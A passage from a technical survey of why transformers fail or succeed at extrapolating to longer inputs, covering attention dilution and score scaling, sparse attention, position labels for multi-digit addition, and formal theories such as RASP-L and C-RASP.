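Li and colleagues describe how dilution affects the rest of the network. When a head averages $N$ independent tokens with roughly equal weights, the standard deviation of its output falls as $1/\sqrt{N}$, so going from 16 tokens to 16,384 divides it by 32. The feed-forward network then receives vectors that cluster much more tightly around their mean than any in training. In the first layer of Llama-3.2-1B, the standard deviation fell at about the $1/\sqrt{N}$ rate for random tokens without positional encoding. It also fell clearly for ordinary sentences, even though their words are not independent.

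Dilution can also erase the difference between two inputs. In *Transformers need glasses!*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 a string of 1s ending in a single 0 and asked for the last digit. It began to answer 1 at about 300 digits, a very short input for a model built to read long documents. They also compared the final vectors that Gemma 7B computes for two strings of 1s, one a digit longer than the other. At around 50 digits, the difference between the vectors was close to the smallest that the number format can represent. Adding a comma after every third digit kept the vectors distinct. Strings of mixed digits could grow longer before their vectors became nearly identical, so strings of 1s are close to a worst case.

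### Filler and competitors

The gap between the target token's score and the other tokens' scores matters more than the number of other tokens. By the same formula, 32,000 tokens that each score 15 below the target together take 1% of the weight, while ten tokens that each score 2 below it take 58%.

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, tested this on five open models with up to 3 billion parameters. Each text contained a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and the model had to give the code. With neutral filler around the sentence, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored at least 96% at every length from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. When similar sentences replaced the filler, it scored 11 to 21%.

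The second result is less alarming because many of the similar sentences gave another code for the same river, about 50 of them at 32,000 tokens, and the text didn't indicate which code was right. In texts of up to 2,048 tokens without such contradictions, accuracy was at least 97%. Liu also measured the attention on the correct sentence in 126,473 trials. The logarithm of that attention explained 35 to 58% of the variance in the loss, while the logarithm of length explained 2 to 8%. Without contradictions, attention explained only 2 to 10%. The study is good evidence that neutral filler does little harm within the training length, but weaker evidence that lost attention causes errors when the question has a clear answer.

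Real documents contain more text that competes for attention than neutral filler does. In *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) hid one error in a log of bank transactions, and the accuracy of Qwen3 models fell sharply as the log grew from 25 operations to 500. They attribute this to dilution, but a longer log also has more operations to check. In searches of whole document collections, *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) identifies dilution as the main bottleneck at a million tokens.

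### Scaling the scores with length

If the required gap grows with the logarithm of length, a natural remedy is to multiply the attention scores by that logarithm. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) tested this in a translation model. It helped significantly when the model was trained on sentences of up to 20 tokens and tested on longer ones, but made no significant difference when training and test lengths matched.

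With a multiplier of $c \ln n$, the weight becomes

$$w = \frac{n^{c\Delta}}{n^{c\Delta} + n - 1}$$

This weight tends to 1 if the gap is larger than $1/c$ and to 0 if it is smaller. Suppose $c = 1/\ln 100$, so that scores stay the same at 100 tokens, double at 10,000 and triple at a million. A gap of 8 then gives weights of 0.97, 0.999 and 0.99996 at those lengths. With a gap of 4, the weight still falls, from 0.36 to 0.23 to 0.14.

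In *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, Nakanishi (2025) let a small model learn a separate multiplier for each length, and the learned values closely followed a logarithm. Nakanishi then trained models with 162 million parameters on 1,024 tokens, with $c$ learned separately for each head. These models could retrieve a seven-digit number from texts about ten times that long, while the standard model failed on all but short ones. The comparison is somewhat biased toward the method because Nakanishi had raised the RoPE base fiftyfold without further training, which hurt the standard model even on short texts. But *Bayesian Attention Mechanism* (2025) also found that the scaling helped with nearly every positional encoding it tested.

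When Nakanishi added the scaling to a model after training, long-text retrieval improved only partly and the loss on short texts rose. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, prove that the right amount of scaling depends on how many other tokens score close to the top one, so a plain logarithm isn't always right. Too little scaling leaves the top tokens tied, and too much puts all the weight on one token. They tried multipliers proportional to $(\ln n)^{\xi}$. Qwen-7B-Chat had the lowest perplexity beyond its training length with $\xi$ between 2 and 2.5, while the multipliers that a 124-million-parameter model learned within its training length fitted a $\xi$ of 0.4 to 0.5.

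Sharper attention helps only if the relevant token already has the highest score. Veličković and colleagues sharpened their trained model's attention whenever it was too spread out, and accuracy at 1,024 items rose only from 53.8% to 57.7%.

### Normalisation and sliding windows

Li and colleagues instead normalised the output of attention, rescaling each vector to a standard mean and spread before the feed-forward network. This restores the vector's usual size, but it amplifies the contributions of irrelevant tokens as well as that of the relevant one. The gains were consistent over 100 seeds but small. At 4,096 items, accuracy rose from 44.2% to 49.2% on the largest-item task and from 38.7% to 44.1% on dictionary lookup.

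A sliding window limits how many tokens compete for attention. In a window of 256 tokens, a gap of 8 gives a weight of 0.92 however long the text is, but the head cannot attend to anything outside the window. Veličković and colleagues add that even a short window can contain more competing items than the head was trained on. In models that mix window layers with global ones, dilution remains in the global layers.

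### Giving irrelevant tokens no weight

Some alternatives to softmax can give a token exactly zero weight. One is $\alpha$-entmax:

$$w_i = \max\big(0,\ (\alpha-1)s_i - \tau\big)^{1/(\alpha-1)}$$

The threshold $\tau$ makes the weights add up to one. With $\alpha = 1.5$, a token whose score is at least 2 higher than all others gets all the weight, even among a million tokens. A token whose score is 1 higher gets at least 25%, whereas softmax could give it 0.03% among 10,000 tokens.

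Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, compared several methods in small models trained on 64 tokens. They also trained language models with 420 million parameters on 2,048 tokens and hid a fact in a text of 16,000. In all of them, half the heads used ALiBi and half had no positional encoding. Accuracy in percent was:

| | Recall, 16,384 tokens | Recall, 65,536 tokens | Reversing, 256 tokens | Hidden fact, 16,000 tokens |
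|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 80.2 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Softmax with logarithmic scaling | 90.6 | 26.7 | 0.0 | 75.2 |
| Entmax | 66.8 | 9.3 | 28.5 | 1.2 |
| Entmax with learned scaling | 99.0 | 95.3 | 96.4 | 97.4 |

Plain entmax, which can give tokens exactly zero weight, did no better than softmax at finding the hidden fact. Most of the improvement on that task came from scaling. When the task was reversing a sequence, scaled softmax failed completely and sparsity mattered more than scaling. Entmax with scaling did best on both tasks, but it scored only 25.4% at 8,000 tokens on a harder version of the hidden-fact test.

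Sparse attention can discard tokens that the task needs. The spread of scores tends to widen as the input grows, so a fixed threshold can exclude too many tokens. The learned scaling addresses this by adapting to both length and content. A cruder method keeps only the 32 highest-scoring tokens, and its accuracy on recall fell from 99.9% at 128 tokens to 6.2% at 256. *TabICLv2* (2026), which presents a model for tabular data, uses scaled softmax because the alternatives need special software and can't use the fast standard routines.

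Softmax with logarithmic scaling scored 95.8% on copying at 4,096 tokens, compared with 86.6% for the sparse method. Every method sorted perfectly at 64 tokens but scored zero at 512, so diluted attention is unlikely to be the only obstacle to sorting longer inputs.

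## Why does the way a problem is written change how far a model extrapolates?

Longer inputs also make it harder to identify which tokens belong together, and how much harder depends partly on how the problem is written. Addition shows this most clearly because the rule is the same at every length and researchers can write the same sum in many ways.

### The order of the digits

To add 387 and 256, people start from the right. They add 7 and 6 to get 13, so they write 3 and carry 1. Then 8 + 5 + 1 is 14, so they write 4 and carry 1, and 3 + 2 + 1 is 6, which gives 643. A language model writes from left to right, so it has to produce the 6 first, but the 6 depends on the carry from the tens, which depends on the carry from the units. Changing the last digit of an input can even change every digit of the answer, since 387 + 212 is 599 but 387 + 213 is 600. When two 100-digit numbers are added,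 the first digit of the answer can depend on all 200 input digits.

With its digits reversed, the same sum is 783 + 652 = 346. The model now writes the units first, and each answer digit needs only two input digits and one carry. The carry isn't written down, but the model can recover it from the previous column. If that column's two input digits add to 10 or more, there was a carry. If they add to 9, there was a carry only if the column's answer digit is 0. Each step therefore depends on at most five tokens, however long the numbers are. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) also notes that, in the usual digit order, carries move from right to left, against the direction in which the model writes.

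The usual order also allows a shortcut that works well on short numbers. A column passes on a carry from its right only if its own digits add to 9, which happens in about one column in ten. A model that checks just the next three columns for a carry can go wrong only where three columns in a row each add to 9. That happens in about 0.7% of random ten-digit sums but about 8% of 100-digit ones, so training on short sums barely penalises the shortcut.

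### Finding the matching digits

Even when the digits are reversed, the model must still locate the ones to add. For two $n$-digit numbers in reversed form, the two digits to add at each step are always $n$ and $2n+1$ tokens back. Training on up to 20 digits covers distances of at most 20 and 41 tokens, while adding 100-digit numbers requires distances of 100 and 201.

*Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (Zhou, Alon and colleagues, 2024) divides addition into two subtasks, finding the right digits and adding them to the carry. The adding has only 200 possible inputs (100 pairs of digits, each with or without a carry), and all of them occur in short sums. Only finding the digits changes with length. When Zhou and colleagues trained models on ten-digit sums and tested them on eleven-digit sums, the models often added together neighbouring digits instead of the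 correct ones.

### Labels for the digits

One remedy is to write each digit's place value after it. In *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks*, Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2021) wrote 832 as "8 10e2 3 10e1 2 10e0". They fine-tuned T5 models already trained on ordinary text. After 1,000 examples in ordinary notation, a 220-million-parameter model scored zero on sums of five or more digits. With place values, the model was close to perfect up to 15 digits. One likely reason for the failure with ordinary notation is that the tokenizer splits numbers inconsistently, for instance 132 into "1" and "32" but 232 into "23" and "2".

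Those tests stayed within the trained lengths, where nearly every notation passed 99.9% once the model had ten million examples. Extrapolation was much harder, even with place values:

- Models trained on up to 15 digits scored zero at 20 digits.
- A model with 770 million parameters, trained on up to 30 digits, scored 20 to 50% at 60 digits. More training data did not help.
- A model with 3 billion parameters, trained on up to 50 digits, scored 98.8% at 60 digits.

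Changing only the seed for the training data moved extrapolation accuracy by 20 to 40 percentage points.

Surprisingly, reversing the digits made extrapolation worse here. The 220-million-parameter model, trained on up to 50 digits, scored 86.2% at 60 digits in the usual order and zero in reverse. Nogueira and colleagues suggest that the usual order helps because the first place value fixes the length of the answer, but they could not confirm this. Some wrong answers skipped place values in the middle of the number, going straight from 10e38 to 10e27. Another weakness of these labels is that a 60-digit sum contains some that never occur in sums of up to 50 digits.

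Index hints, a method from 2023, put an arbitrary label before each digit so that the model doesn't need to count places. With hints, the reversed sum above becomes a7b8c3 + a6b5c2 = a3b4c6. After writing "b", the model can find the earlier b's and use the digits that follow them. In training, the labels start at a random point in a long list of symbols, so the model trains on labels from late in the list even when the sums are short.

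Zhou and colleagues trained models with 25 million parameters on 30 million sums of up to 40 digits. They combined reversed digits and index hints with randomised positions and FIRE, a learned bias based on distance relative to position in the text. The best of ten runs scored over 98% at 100 digits. Without hints, none of the four position encodings tested extrapolated. With digits in the usual order, accuracy declined beyond 60 digits, as it did when any of the other three encodings replaced FIRE. How far the models extrapolated also depended heavily on the length of the training sums. Models trained on up to 10 digits did not extrapolate, while those trained on up to 20 reached 25, those trained on up to 30 reached 45, and those trained on up to 40 reached 100.

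This result was fragile. All ten runs were perfect at trained lengths, but McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* that accuracy at longer lengths ranged from near perfect at 100 digits to zero at 90. The initial weights and the order of the training data both affected accuracy. A model ten times larger was no more consistent.

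### Building the labels into the position encoding

Index hints double the length of the text, and the model has to write the hints as well as the digits. McLeish and colleagues put each digit's label into the position encoding instead. Their Abacus embeddings add a learned vector to each digit that encodes the digit's place within its own number. In 783 + 652 = 346, which is 387 + 256 = 643 with the digits reversed, the digits 7, 6 and 3 share one vector, and 8, 5 and 4 share the next. During training, the position count starts at a random number between 1 and 100.

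McLeish and colleagues trained models on reversed sums of up to 20 digits, each for one day on a single graphics processor. The models averaged up to 99% accuracy at 100 digits over three runs. On sums of 21 to 100 digits, a standard transformer with Abacus embeddings averaged 92.9%, and a version that reused its layers and received the input again at each one averaged 99.1%. The models worked up to about 120 digits, which is about where the trained vectors end. A count that starts at 100 and runs for 20 digits ends near 120.

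Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024) independently developed nearly the same method in *Position Coupling*. They give all the digits in a column the same position number, in both the inputs and the answer. They also pad the shorter number with zeros and reverse only the answer. Their one-layer models extrapolated much further than those with index hints. They counted a length as reached if the median accuracy over eight runs was above 95%. Models trained on up to 10 digits reached 70, those trained on up to 20 reached 135, and those trained on up to 30 reached 200, the longest length tested. With their own version of index hints, models trained on up to 30 digits reached no further than 50 and failed completely from 70 digits on.

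| Method | Trained up to | Tested at | Accuracy | Runs behind the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place values, usual order | 50 digits | 60 digits | 98.8% | Largest of four models |
| Index hints, reversed | 40 digits | 100 digits | Over 98% | Best of ten |
| Abacus embeddings, reversed | 20 digits | 100 digits | Up to 99% | Mean of three |
| Position coupling, reversed answer | 30 digits | 200 digits | Over 95% | Median of eight |

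A mean or a median is stronger evidence than the best of ten runs, but Cho and colleagues kept the version of each model with the lowest loss on 200-digit sums. This means they used test-length problems to choose the version, though not to train it. Someone without such problems might choose a worse version.

Cho and colleagues also proved that one layer with two heads is enough to add numbers of up to

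$$2^{\lfloor (d-17)/2 \rfloor} - 2$$

digits, where $d$ is the length of each token's vector. With $d = 57$, that is over a million digits. Trained models had attention patterns similar to those in the proof. One head attended to the two digits of the current column, and the other attended to the three tokens that reveal the carry.

### Adding many numbers

If a sum contains thirty numbers instead of two, each digit of the answer depends on thirty digits plus a carry. In *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count*, Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024) had the model write out running totals, so that each step adds only two numbers. They also gave every digit an additional label showing which number it belongs to.

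Two-layer models trained to add up to 10 numbers of up to 10 digits had a median accuracy of at least 90% for every combination up to 30 numbers of 30 digits. The largest of these problems needs 1,023 correct tokens in a row, so 90% accuracy implies about one error per 10,000 tokens. Both the labels and the running totals were necessary. Models with running totals but no labels failed at 13 numbers of 13 digits, and models with labels but no running totals had close to zero accuracy on anything larger than in training.

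With the same approach, models trained on numbers of up to 10 digits could multiply 20-digit numbers by 15-digit ones with a median accuracy of at least 78%.

### Results since 2024

*Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) describes ordinary transformers as struggling to extrapolate even on binary addition without index hints. Other aids can replace these hints. A survey table in *Position as Probability* (2025) lists attention bias calibration, which adds a fixed bias to attention, as reaching 100% accuracy on 50-digit sums after training on 6 digits.

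Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, went further by changing the training. Their 14-million-parameter model, which had no positional encoding, first learned reversed sums of up to 16 digits from correct examples. In each later round, it answered sums one digit longer and then trained on its own answers instead of labels. It eventually reached nearly perfect accuracy on 100-digit sums.

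The method also worked in the usual order: a model that started with 10 digits stayed above 98% accuracy up to 70 digits. But this succeeded only when Lee and colleagues discarded answers much shorter than the longest ones. Otherwise the model's mistakes entered its training data and performance collapsed. Each round extrapolates by only one digit, and by the end the model has trained on nearly every length in the test. Still, the results show that a standard transformer can learn to add long numbers without labels.

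Labels helped much less when Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, added them to a pretrained language model. They trained Qwen3-0.6B on sums of up to 20 digits, with and without Abacus-style positions:

| | Up to 20 digits | 21–22 digits | 23–24 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without labels | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| With Abacus-style labels | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |

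The gain is large, but McLeish and colleagues' models, trained on the same lengths, were still accurate at 100 digits. Barman and colleagues' standard set-up uses only 50,000 examples, compared with 20 million for McLeish and colleagues, and starts from a model that already had its own way of handling numbers. Either difference could explain the gap, but the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

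Large commercial models have made errors that fit the same account. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models from 2025 on random sums of two numbers with up to 100 digits each. Every model that worked without running code became much less accurate as the numbers grew. Misaligned numbers and wrong carries explained 87.9% of the errors by Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% of those by GPT-5 and 92.4% of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The carry errors occurred in columns that add up to 9 or 10, where a carry is easiest to get wrong. Claude made mostly carry errors, while the other two models mostly misaligned the numbers.

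Tokenisation probably contributes to the misalignment. GPT-5's tokenizer cuts a number into groups of three digits from the left, so 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7. The model was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, which leaves no short group at the end. But models whose tokenizers split numbers into single digits misaligned them more often overall, so doing so is not a complete solution.

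The study shows that finding the matching digits and anticipating carries remained difficult for much larger models. Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better when it could run code, because it then usually calculated the sum with a short program. The study does not measure extrapolation directly, because the lengths of the sums in these models' training data are unknown.

### Do the labels give away the solution?

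One objection is that labels put part of the solution into the input, because someone has to know which digits belong together before labelling them. Lee and colleagues add that such aids are specific to one task, and that it's unclear how far they would carry over to general-purpose models. Labelling the columns of a sum also has little practical use, because a calculator can already do the addition.

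Barman and colleagues reply that Abacus labels contain neither the rule for carrying nor a procedure for working through the columns, so the model still has to learn to add. This makes the labels useful for diagnosis. If a model fails without them and succeeds with them, it could already add but lacked a reliable way to find the matching digits.

The reply is convincing up to a point, but a high score with labels doesn't show that the model would extrapolate without them. Labels aren't always enough either, since Zhou and colleagues' runs had the same labels and very different results. In another experiment, Barman and colleagues gave small models direct access to digits already sorted into columns. GPT-2 small's accuracy was 99.5% up to six digits, 58% at seven and eight, and 1.4% at nine and ten. Unfamiliar labels might explain this drop, since training on six digits covers only the first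 few columns unless the count starts at random points. Either way, lining up the digits was not enough to produce a model that adds at any length.

### Beyond arithmetic

The same methods work on some other tasks where people can specify in advance which tokens belong together. Cho and colleagues tested position coupling on a task based on Minesweeper, in which the model fills each empty cell of a board with the number of mines around it. They gave every cell one label for its row and another for its column. After training on boards 5 to 9 cells wide, the model's accuracy stayed above 98% up to a width of 12 and was near 90% at 14. A model without positional encoding failed even at the sizes it was trained on.

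Coupling also helped models decide whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. When the model wrote a running answer after each bit and the labels matched each answer to its bit, it was nearly perfect up to 100 bits. With running answers but ordinary encodings, the best models managed about 35 bits.

Sorting shows how narrow the benefit can be. McLeish and colleagues trained models to sort up to 10 numbers of up to 10 digits, then tested them on longer numbers and longer lists. Accuracy in percent was:

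| | FIRE | Abacus |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers of up to 30 digits | 55.3 | 68.6 |
| Lists of up to 30 numbers | 21.4 | 9.7 |
| Both | 3.7 | 2.7 |

Abacus embeddings label a digit's place within its number, so it makes sense that they help with longer numbers. They don't label a number's place in a list, and on longer lists they did worse than FIRE.

*The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) removes part of the manual work by training the model to predict the position label of each token it writes, so nobody has to know the answer's labels in advance. This helps with tasks where the right labels depend on the content of the input. The training examples still need correct labels, so someone has to understand the structure of the task.

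Ordinary text rarely has such a clear structure. A pronoun may refer to a name three words back or three pages back, and no simple rule gives both the same label. McLeish and colleagues showed that Abacus embeddings can be combined with general encodings such as RoPE, but they did not test any natural-language tasks. Cho and colleagues leave tasks with a hidden or unknown structure to future work.

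## Which tasks can a transformer extrapolate on?

On some tasks, transformers extrapolate without labels that show which tokens belong together. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) trained ordinary transformers from scratch on seven tasks. The models used learned absolute position embeddings, and every position occurred in training.

| Task | Longest training input | Result on longer inputs |
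|---|---|---|
| Count from one number up to another | 60 | Nearly perfect up to 150 |
| Find the most frequent symbol | 10 | Median accuracy of 50% at 60 |
| Copy a string of distinct symbols | 40 | Perfect at 50 |
| Sort a list | 35 | Strong at 50 |
| Copy a string made of two repeating symbols | Various | Failed |
| Add two numbers | Various | No better than chance five tokens past training |
| Parity (is the number of 1s odd?) | Various | No better than chance five tokens past training |

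How hard a task is for people is a poor guide to whether a transformer can extrapolate on it. Transformers can extrapolate on sorting but not on parity, and how well they extrapolate on copying depends on whether symbols repeat.

### Short programs

Zhou and colleagues conjecture that a transformer extrapolates on a task if a short RASP-L program solves it at every length. RASP-L is based on RASP, a 2021 programming language that contains only operations a transformer can perform. A program can change each token's value separately, as a feed-forward network does. For each token, it can also select earlier tokens by some test and average their values, as attention does. Programs have no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each line of a RASP-L program needs at most one layer.

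RASP-L leaves out operations that a transformer could perform in principle but would struggle to learn. Its numbers are all small integers. A program can compare two positions or move to the next or previous one, but it can't do other arithmetic on positions, such as halving them. Position vectors that allow halving in a 20-token input may not allow it in a 50-token one.

The conjecture has three conditions:

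- A single transformer can compute the right next token at every input length.
- A simple RASP-L program describes that computation.
- The training data are varied enough to rule out any shorter program that fits them but fails on longer inputs.

These conditions are based on the idea that transformers tend to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits the training data. In the earlier example of two rules that agree on all short strings, a transformer would then tend to learn "more a's than b's" rather than "more a's than b's among the first ten symbols", because the second rule needs an extra test of position, which makes its program longer.

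The idea also explains the two copying results. If all symbols are distinct, the model can find the earlier occurrence of the symbol it has just written and copy the symbol that followed it. If the string contains only two symbols, each occurs many times, so the model has to work out its place in the string, which requires arithmetic on positions.

An addition experiment supports the third condition. Models given index hints and digits in the usual order extrapolated on random sums but failed completely on sums with the longest possible chain of carries, such as 381 + 619 = 1000. On random sums, a model can take the shortcut of checking only a few columns for carries. When Zhou and colleagues trained models on chains of every length, the models also extrapolated on the sums with the longest chains.

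The conjecture has two weaknesses. Zhou and colleagues classed tasks as hard because they could not write simple programs for them, but such programs may still exist. A short program may also be hard to learn. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) suggests that a small transformer might find one by chance, but that a large transformer with random initial weights would at first mix many computations chaotically. Zhou and colleagues offer RASP-L as a way to predict results and don't claim that trained weights match the program.

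### Programs that count

C-RASP is a stricter language in which researchers can prove that no program for a task exists. In its basic form, counting is the only way to move information between tokens. At each position $i$, a program can check the current symbol, combine true-or-false values, and add, subtract or compare numbers. It can also count the positions so far at which some statement $P$ is true:

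$$N(i) = \#[\,j \le i : P(j)\,]$$

A transformer can compare how many times two tokens have appeared so far. An attention head that attends equally to all tokens up to position $i$ can compute the fraction $N(i)/i$, where $N(i)$ is the number of times a given token has appeared. Both fractions have the same denominator at a given position, so the token with the larger fraction has appeared more often.

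For majority, the program accepts a string if it has more a's than b's:

$$\begin{aligned}
A(i) &= \#[\,j \le i : x_j = \text{a}\,] \\
B(i) &= \#[\,j \le i : x_j = \text{b}\,] \\
\text{Accept}(i) &= \big(A(i) > B(i)\big)
\end{aligned}$$

The value at the last position is the answer. For "abbaa", the final counts are 3 and 2, so the program accepts. The same three lines work for a string of any length.

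Balanced brackets need one more step. The closing brackets must never outnumber the opening ones, and the totals must match at the end:

$$\begin{aligned}
O(i) &= \#[\,j \le i : x_j = \text{"("}\,] \\
C(i) &= \#[\,j \le i : x_j = \text{")"}\,] \\
\text{Bad}(i) &= \big(C(i) > O(i)\big) \\
V(i) &= \#[\,j \le i : \text{Bad}(j)\,] \\
\text{Accept}(i) &= \big(V(i) = 0 \text{ and } O(i) = C(i)\big)
\end{aligned}$$

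The string "())(" shows why the program has to count violations:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | ( | ) | ) | ( |
| Opened so far, $O$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Closed so far, $C$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Bad | No | No | Yes | No |
| Violations so far, $V$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The totals match at the end, but the program rejects the string because of the violation at position 3. Counting violations requires a second attention layer because it uses $O$ and $C$, which the first layer computes.

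No program of this kind computes parity. On a string of only 1s, every check of the current symbol gives the same result at every position, so a count of those results either stays at zero or rises by one each time. Sums and differences of such counts are therefore linear in the position. A comparison of two linear functions eventually stays true or stays false, so a count of the positions where it holds eventually becomes linear too, and the same reasoning applies to every later step. Beyond some length the program's answer never changes, but the correct answer changes with every added 1.

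A program that could tell odd positions from even ones would solve this special case, but *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* proves that parity of arbitrary strings remains impossible even with this ability.

### What theory guarantees

The same paper turns the conjecture into a theorem about an idealised learner. For each length $n$, the learner considers transformers that can read $n$ tokens and keeps those that are right on every input of up to $n/2$ tokens. Among these, it picks one with nearly the lowest possible value of a regulariser, which here is a penalty for complexity. The penalty adds up the number of layers and heads, the numerical precision, the size of the weights and this term:

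$$\sum_{l,h}\ \sum_{j=1}^{n} \left| p_1^{\top} K_{l,h}^{\top} Q_{l,h}\, p_j \right|^2$$

Here $p_j$ is the vector for position $j$, and $K_{l,h}$ and $Q_{l,h}$ are the key and query matrices of head $h$ in layer $l$. The term penalises attention that depends on position alone. Without the penalty, a model could accidentally attend to tokens at distances that never occurred in training.

If a C-RASP program solves the task and $n$ is large enough, the learner's choice after training on inputs of up to $n/2$ tokens is correct on all inputs of up to $n$ tokens. The program may use local position information, such as "the previous token", and periodic position information, such as "an even position". If it uses neither, the guarantee also covers NoPE models.

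The proof works by elimination. A limit on the penalty leaves only finitely many different algorithms. Each wrong one makes its first mistake at some length. Once the training inputs reach the largest of these lengths, only correct algorithms remain.

Unlike ordinary training, this learner fits every short input perfectly and finds nearly the best solution under a penalty that standard training does not include. Its attention scores also grow with the logarithm of input length, as in the remedy for dilution described earlier. The theorem covers learned absolute positions and NoPE but not RoPE. It gives no minimum length for the training inputs, which is the subject of the next section.

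The paper also identifies tasks that C-RASP programs can't do. When a basic C-RASP program processes the second half of an input, its only information about the first half comes from its counts. With ten counts, the first 100 bits have at most $101^{10}$, or about $10^{20}$, possible summaries. But there are about $10^{30}$ strings of 100 bits, so some different strings must have the same summary, and the program can't copy both correctly. A similar argument shows that no program can add numbers of every length, even with local and periodic position information.

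Experiments matched these predictions closely. The researchers trained models on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of 101 to 150 tokens. They used eight algorithmic tasks and 17 sets of strings that a machine with finite memory can recognise. Models extrapolated on the 13 sets for which the researchers had found a C-RASP program and failed on the four for which they had proved that none exists. One of those four is the set of strings of a's, b's and e's in which the last symbol other than e is b. The researchers chose each model's settings by its performance at lengths up to 100, so the test was less demanding than the 50-token training limit suggests.

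### Answers that depend on few tokens

Counting suits tasks like majority, but many others require a model to find a few relevant tokens and ignore the rest. *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers* analyses inputs in which $k$ tokens determine the answer and the others are random filler. It proves that an idealised form of attention, which scores sets of $k$ tokens instead of single tokens, extrapolates if $k$ doesn't increase with input length and the relevant tokens stay within a fixed distance of each other. Position coupling can remove the distance condition by giving related tokens that are far apart nearby position numbers.

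The guarantee is weak unless the task allows an almost perfect solution. If some solution of this kind has an error of at most $\delta$ at every length, a model that trains on up to $L$ tokens has an error at length $\bar L$ of at most

$$\eta_L\, \eta_{\bar L}\, L\, \bar L^2\, \delta$$

The factors $\eta$ measure how much the likely positions of the relevant tokens change with length. In the paper's standard example, $\eta_L = L$ and $\eta_{\bar L} = \bar L$, so going from 50 to 500 tokens multiplies $\delta$ by about $3 \times 10^{11}$, although the paper does not minimize this factor.

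In practice, models did much better than this bound. In one experiment, the input alternated between symbols and bits, and the model had to give the parity of only the bits that followed special symbols. The models used RoPE, and training skipped some position numbers so that it also covered the high numbers used in the test. After training on inputs of 20 to 50 tokens with at most eight special symbols, the models were nearly perfect on inputs of up to 500 tokens. Extrapolation got worse as the number of relevant bits grew.

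Transformers can therefore extrapolate on the parity of a few bits among many. They also extrapolate on majority, which depends on every token, so the answer doesn't have to depend on only a few tokens.

### Sensitivity

Parity and majority both depend on every bit, but they react differently to a change in one bit. Flipping any bit changes the parity, while flipping a bit changes the majority only if the vote is nearly tied. The average sensitivity of a function $f$ is the number of bits that would change the answer if flipped, averaged over random inputs $x$ of length $n$:

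$$\text{as}_n(f) = \mathbb{E}_x\,\Big|\big\{\, i : f(x) \ne f(x^{\oplus i}) \,\big\}\Big|$$

Here $x^{\oplus i}$ is $x$ with bit $i$ flipped. For 101 bits, the average sensitivity is 101 for parity and about 8 for majority. It grows in proportion to $n$ for parity but only as $\sqrt n$ for majority. If a function depends on only $k$ bits, its average sensitivity never exceeds $k$.

Hahn and Rofin (2024) argued that a function is hard to learn if it is highly sensitive, meaning that small changes to the input alter the answer. As *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) summarises the argument, small changes to the weights then alter the answer too. Weights that compute a sensitive function such as parity therefore lie in narrow, isolated dips in the loss, which gradual training can easily miss.

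This explanation is compatible with transformers being able to compute parity, and Altabaa and colleagues cite a proof that a transformer with an idealised form of attention can. However, the theory applies only to true-or-false functions of random bits.

### A test of seven theories

Altabaa and colleagues compared seven theories on the same tasks, adding proofs of their own where a theory had not yet made a prediction. Each theory labels a task easy or hard:

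- Star-free: each head attends to exactly one earlier token, so a model can track the order of events but can't count.
- AC⁰: fixed-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates, which can simulate heads that attend to exactly one token in either direction.
- TC⁰: the same circuits with extra gates that switch on when enough inputs are on. These circuits can simulate ordinary attention, but may also do things that no transformer can.
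- C-RASP: programs that count, here without any position information.
- MPC (massively parallel computation): tokens are like computers that exchange limited messages over a fixed number of rounds, with unlimited computation in between.
- BAPO (bounded attention prefix oracle): the later part of an input receives only a short summary of the earlier part and a fixed number of its tokens.
- Sensitivity: a task is hard if its average sensitivity grows in proportion to length.

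Altabaa and colleagues trained each model on 8,192 examples of sizes 8 to 32 and tested it on sizes up to 256, where size is the number of bits, symbols, bracket pairs or graph nodes. For each task, they trained 27 configurations (three model sizes times nine positional encodings) with five seeds each, for a total of 135 models. They counted a task as solved if at least one model's accuracy stayed above 90% at every size up to 256. For most tasks, they adjusted accuracy for guessing.

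The induction tasks use strings of four different symbols. A hop goes back to the previous occurrence of the current symbol and then moves one place forward. In the table, E means easy, H means hard, and a dash means the theory does not apply.

| Task | Star-free | AC⁰ | TC⁰ | C-RASP | MPC | BAPO | Sensitivity | Extrapolated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are all (or any) bits 1? | E | E | E | E | E | E | E | Yes |
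| Majority | H | H | E | E | E | H | E | Yes |
| Parity | H | H | E | H | E | E | H | No |
| AND or OR of a few fixed bits | E | E | E | E | E | E | E | Yes |
| Parity of a few fixed bits | E | E | E | E | E | E | E | Yes |
| Binary addition | H | E | E | H | E | H | E | No |
| One bracket type, limited depth | E | E | E | E | E | E | – | No |
| One bracket type, any depth | H | H | E | E | E | H | – | Yes |
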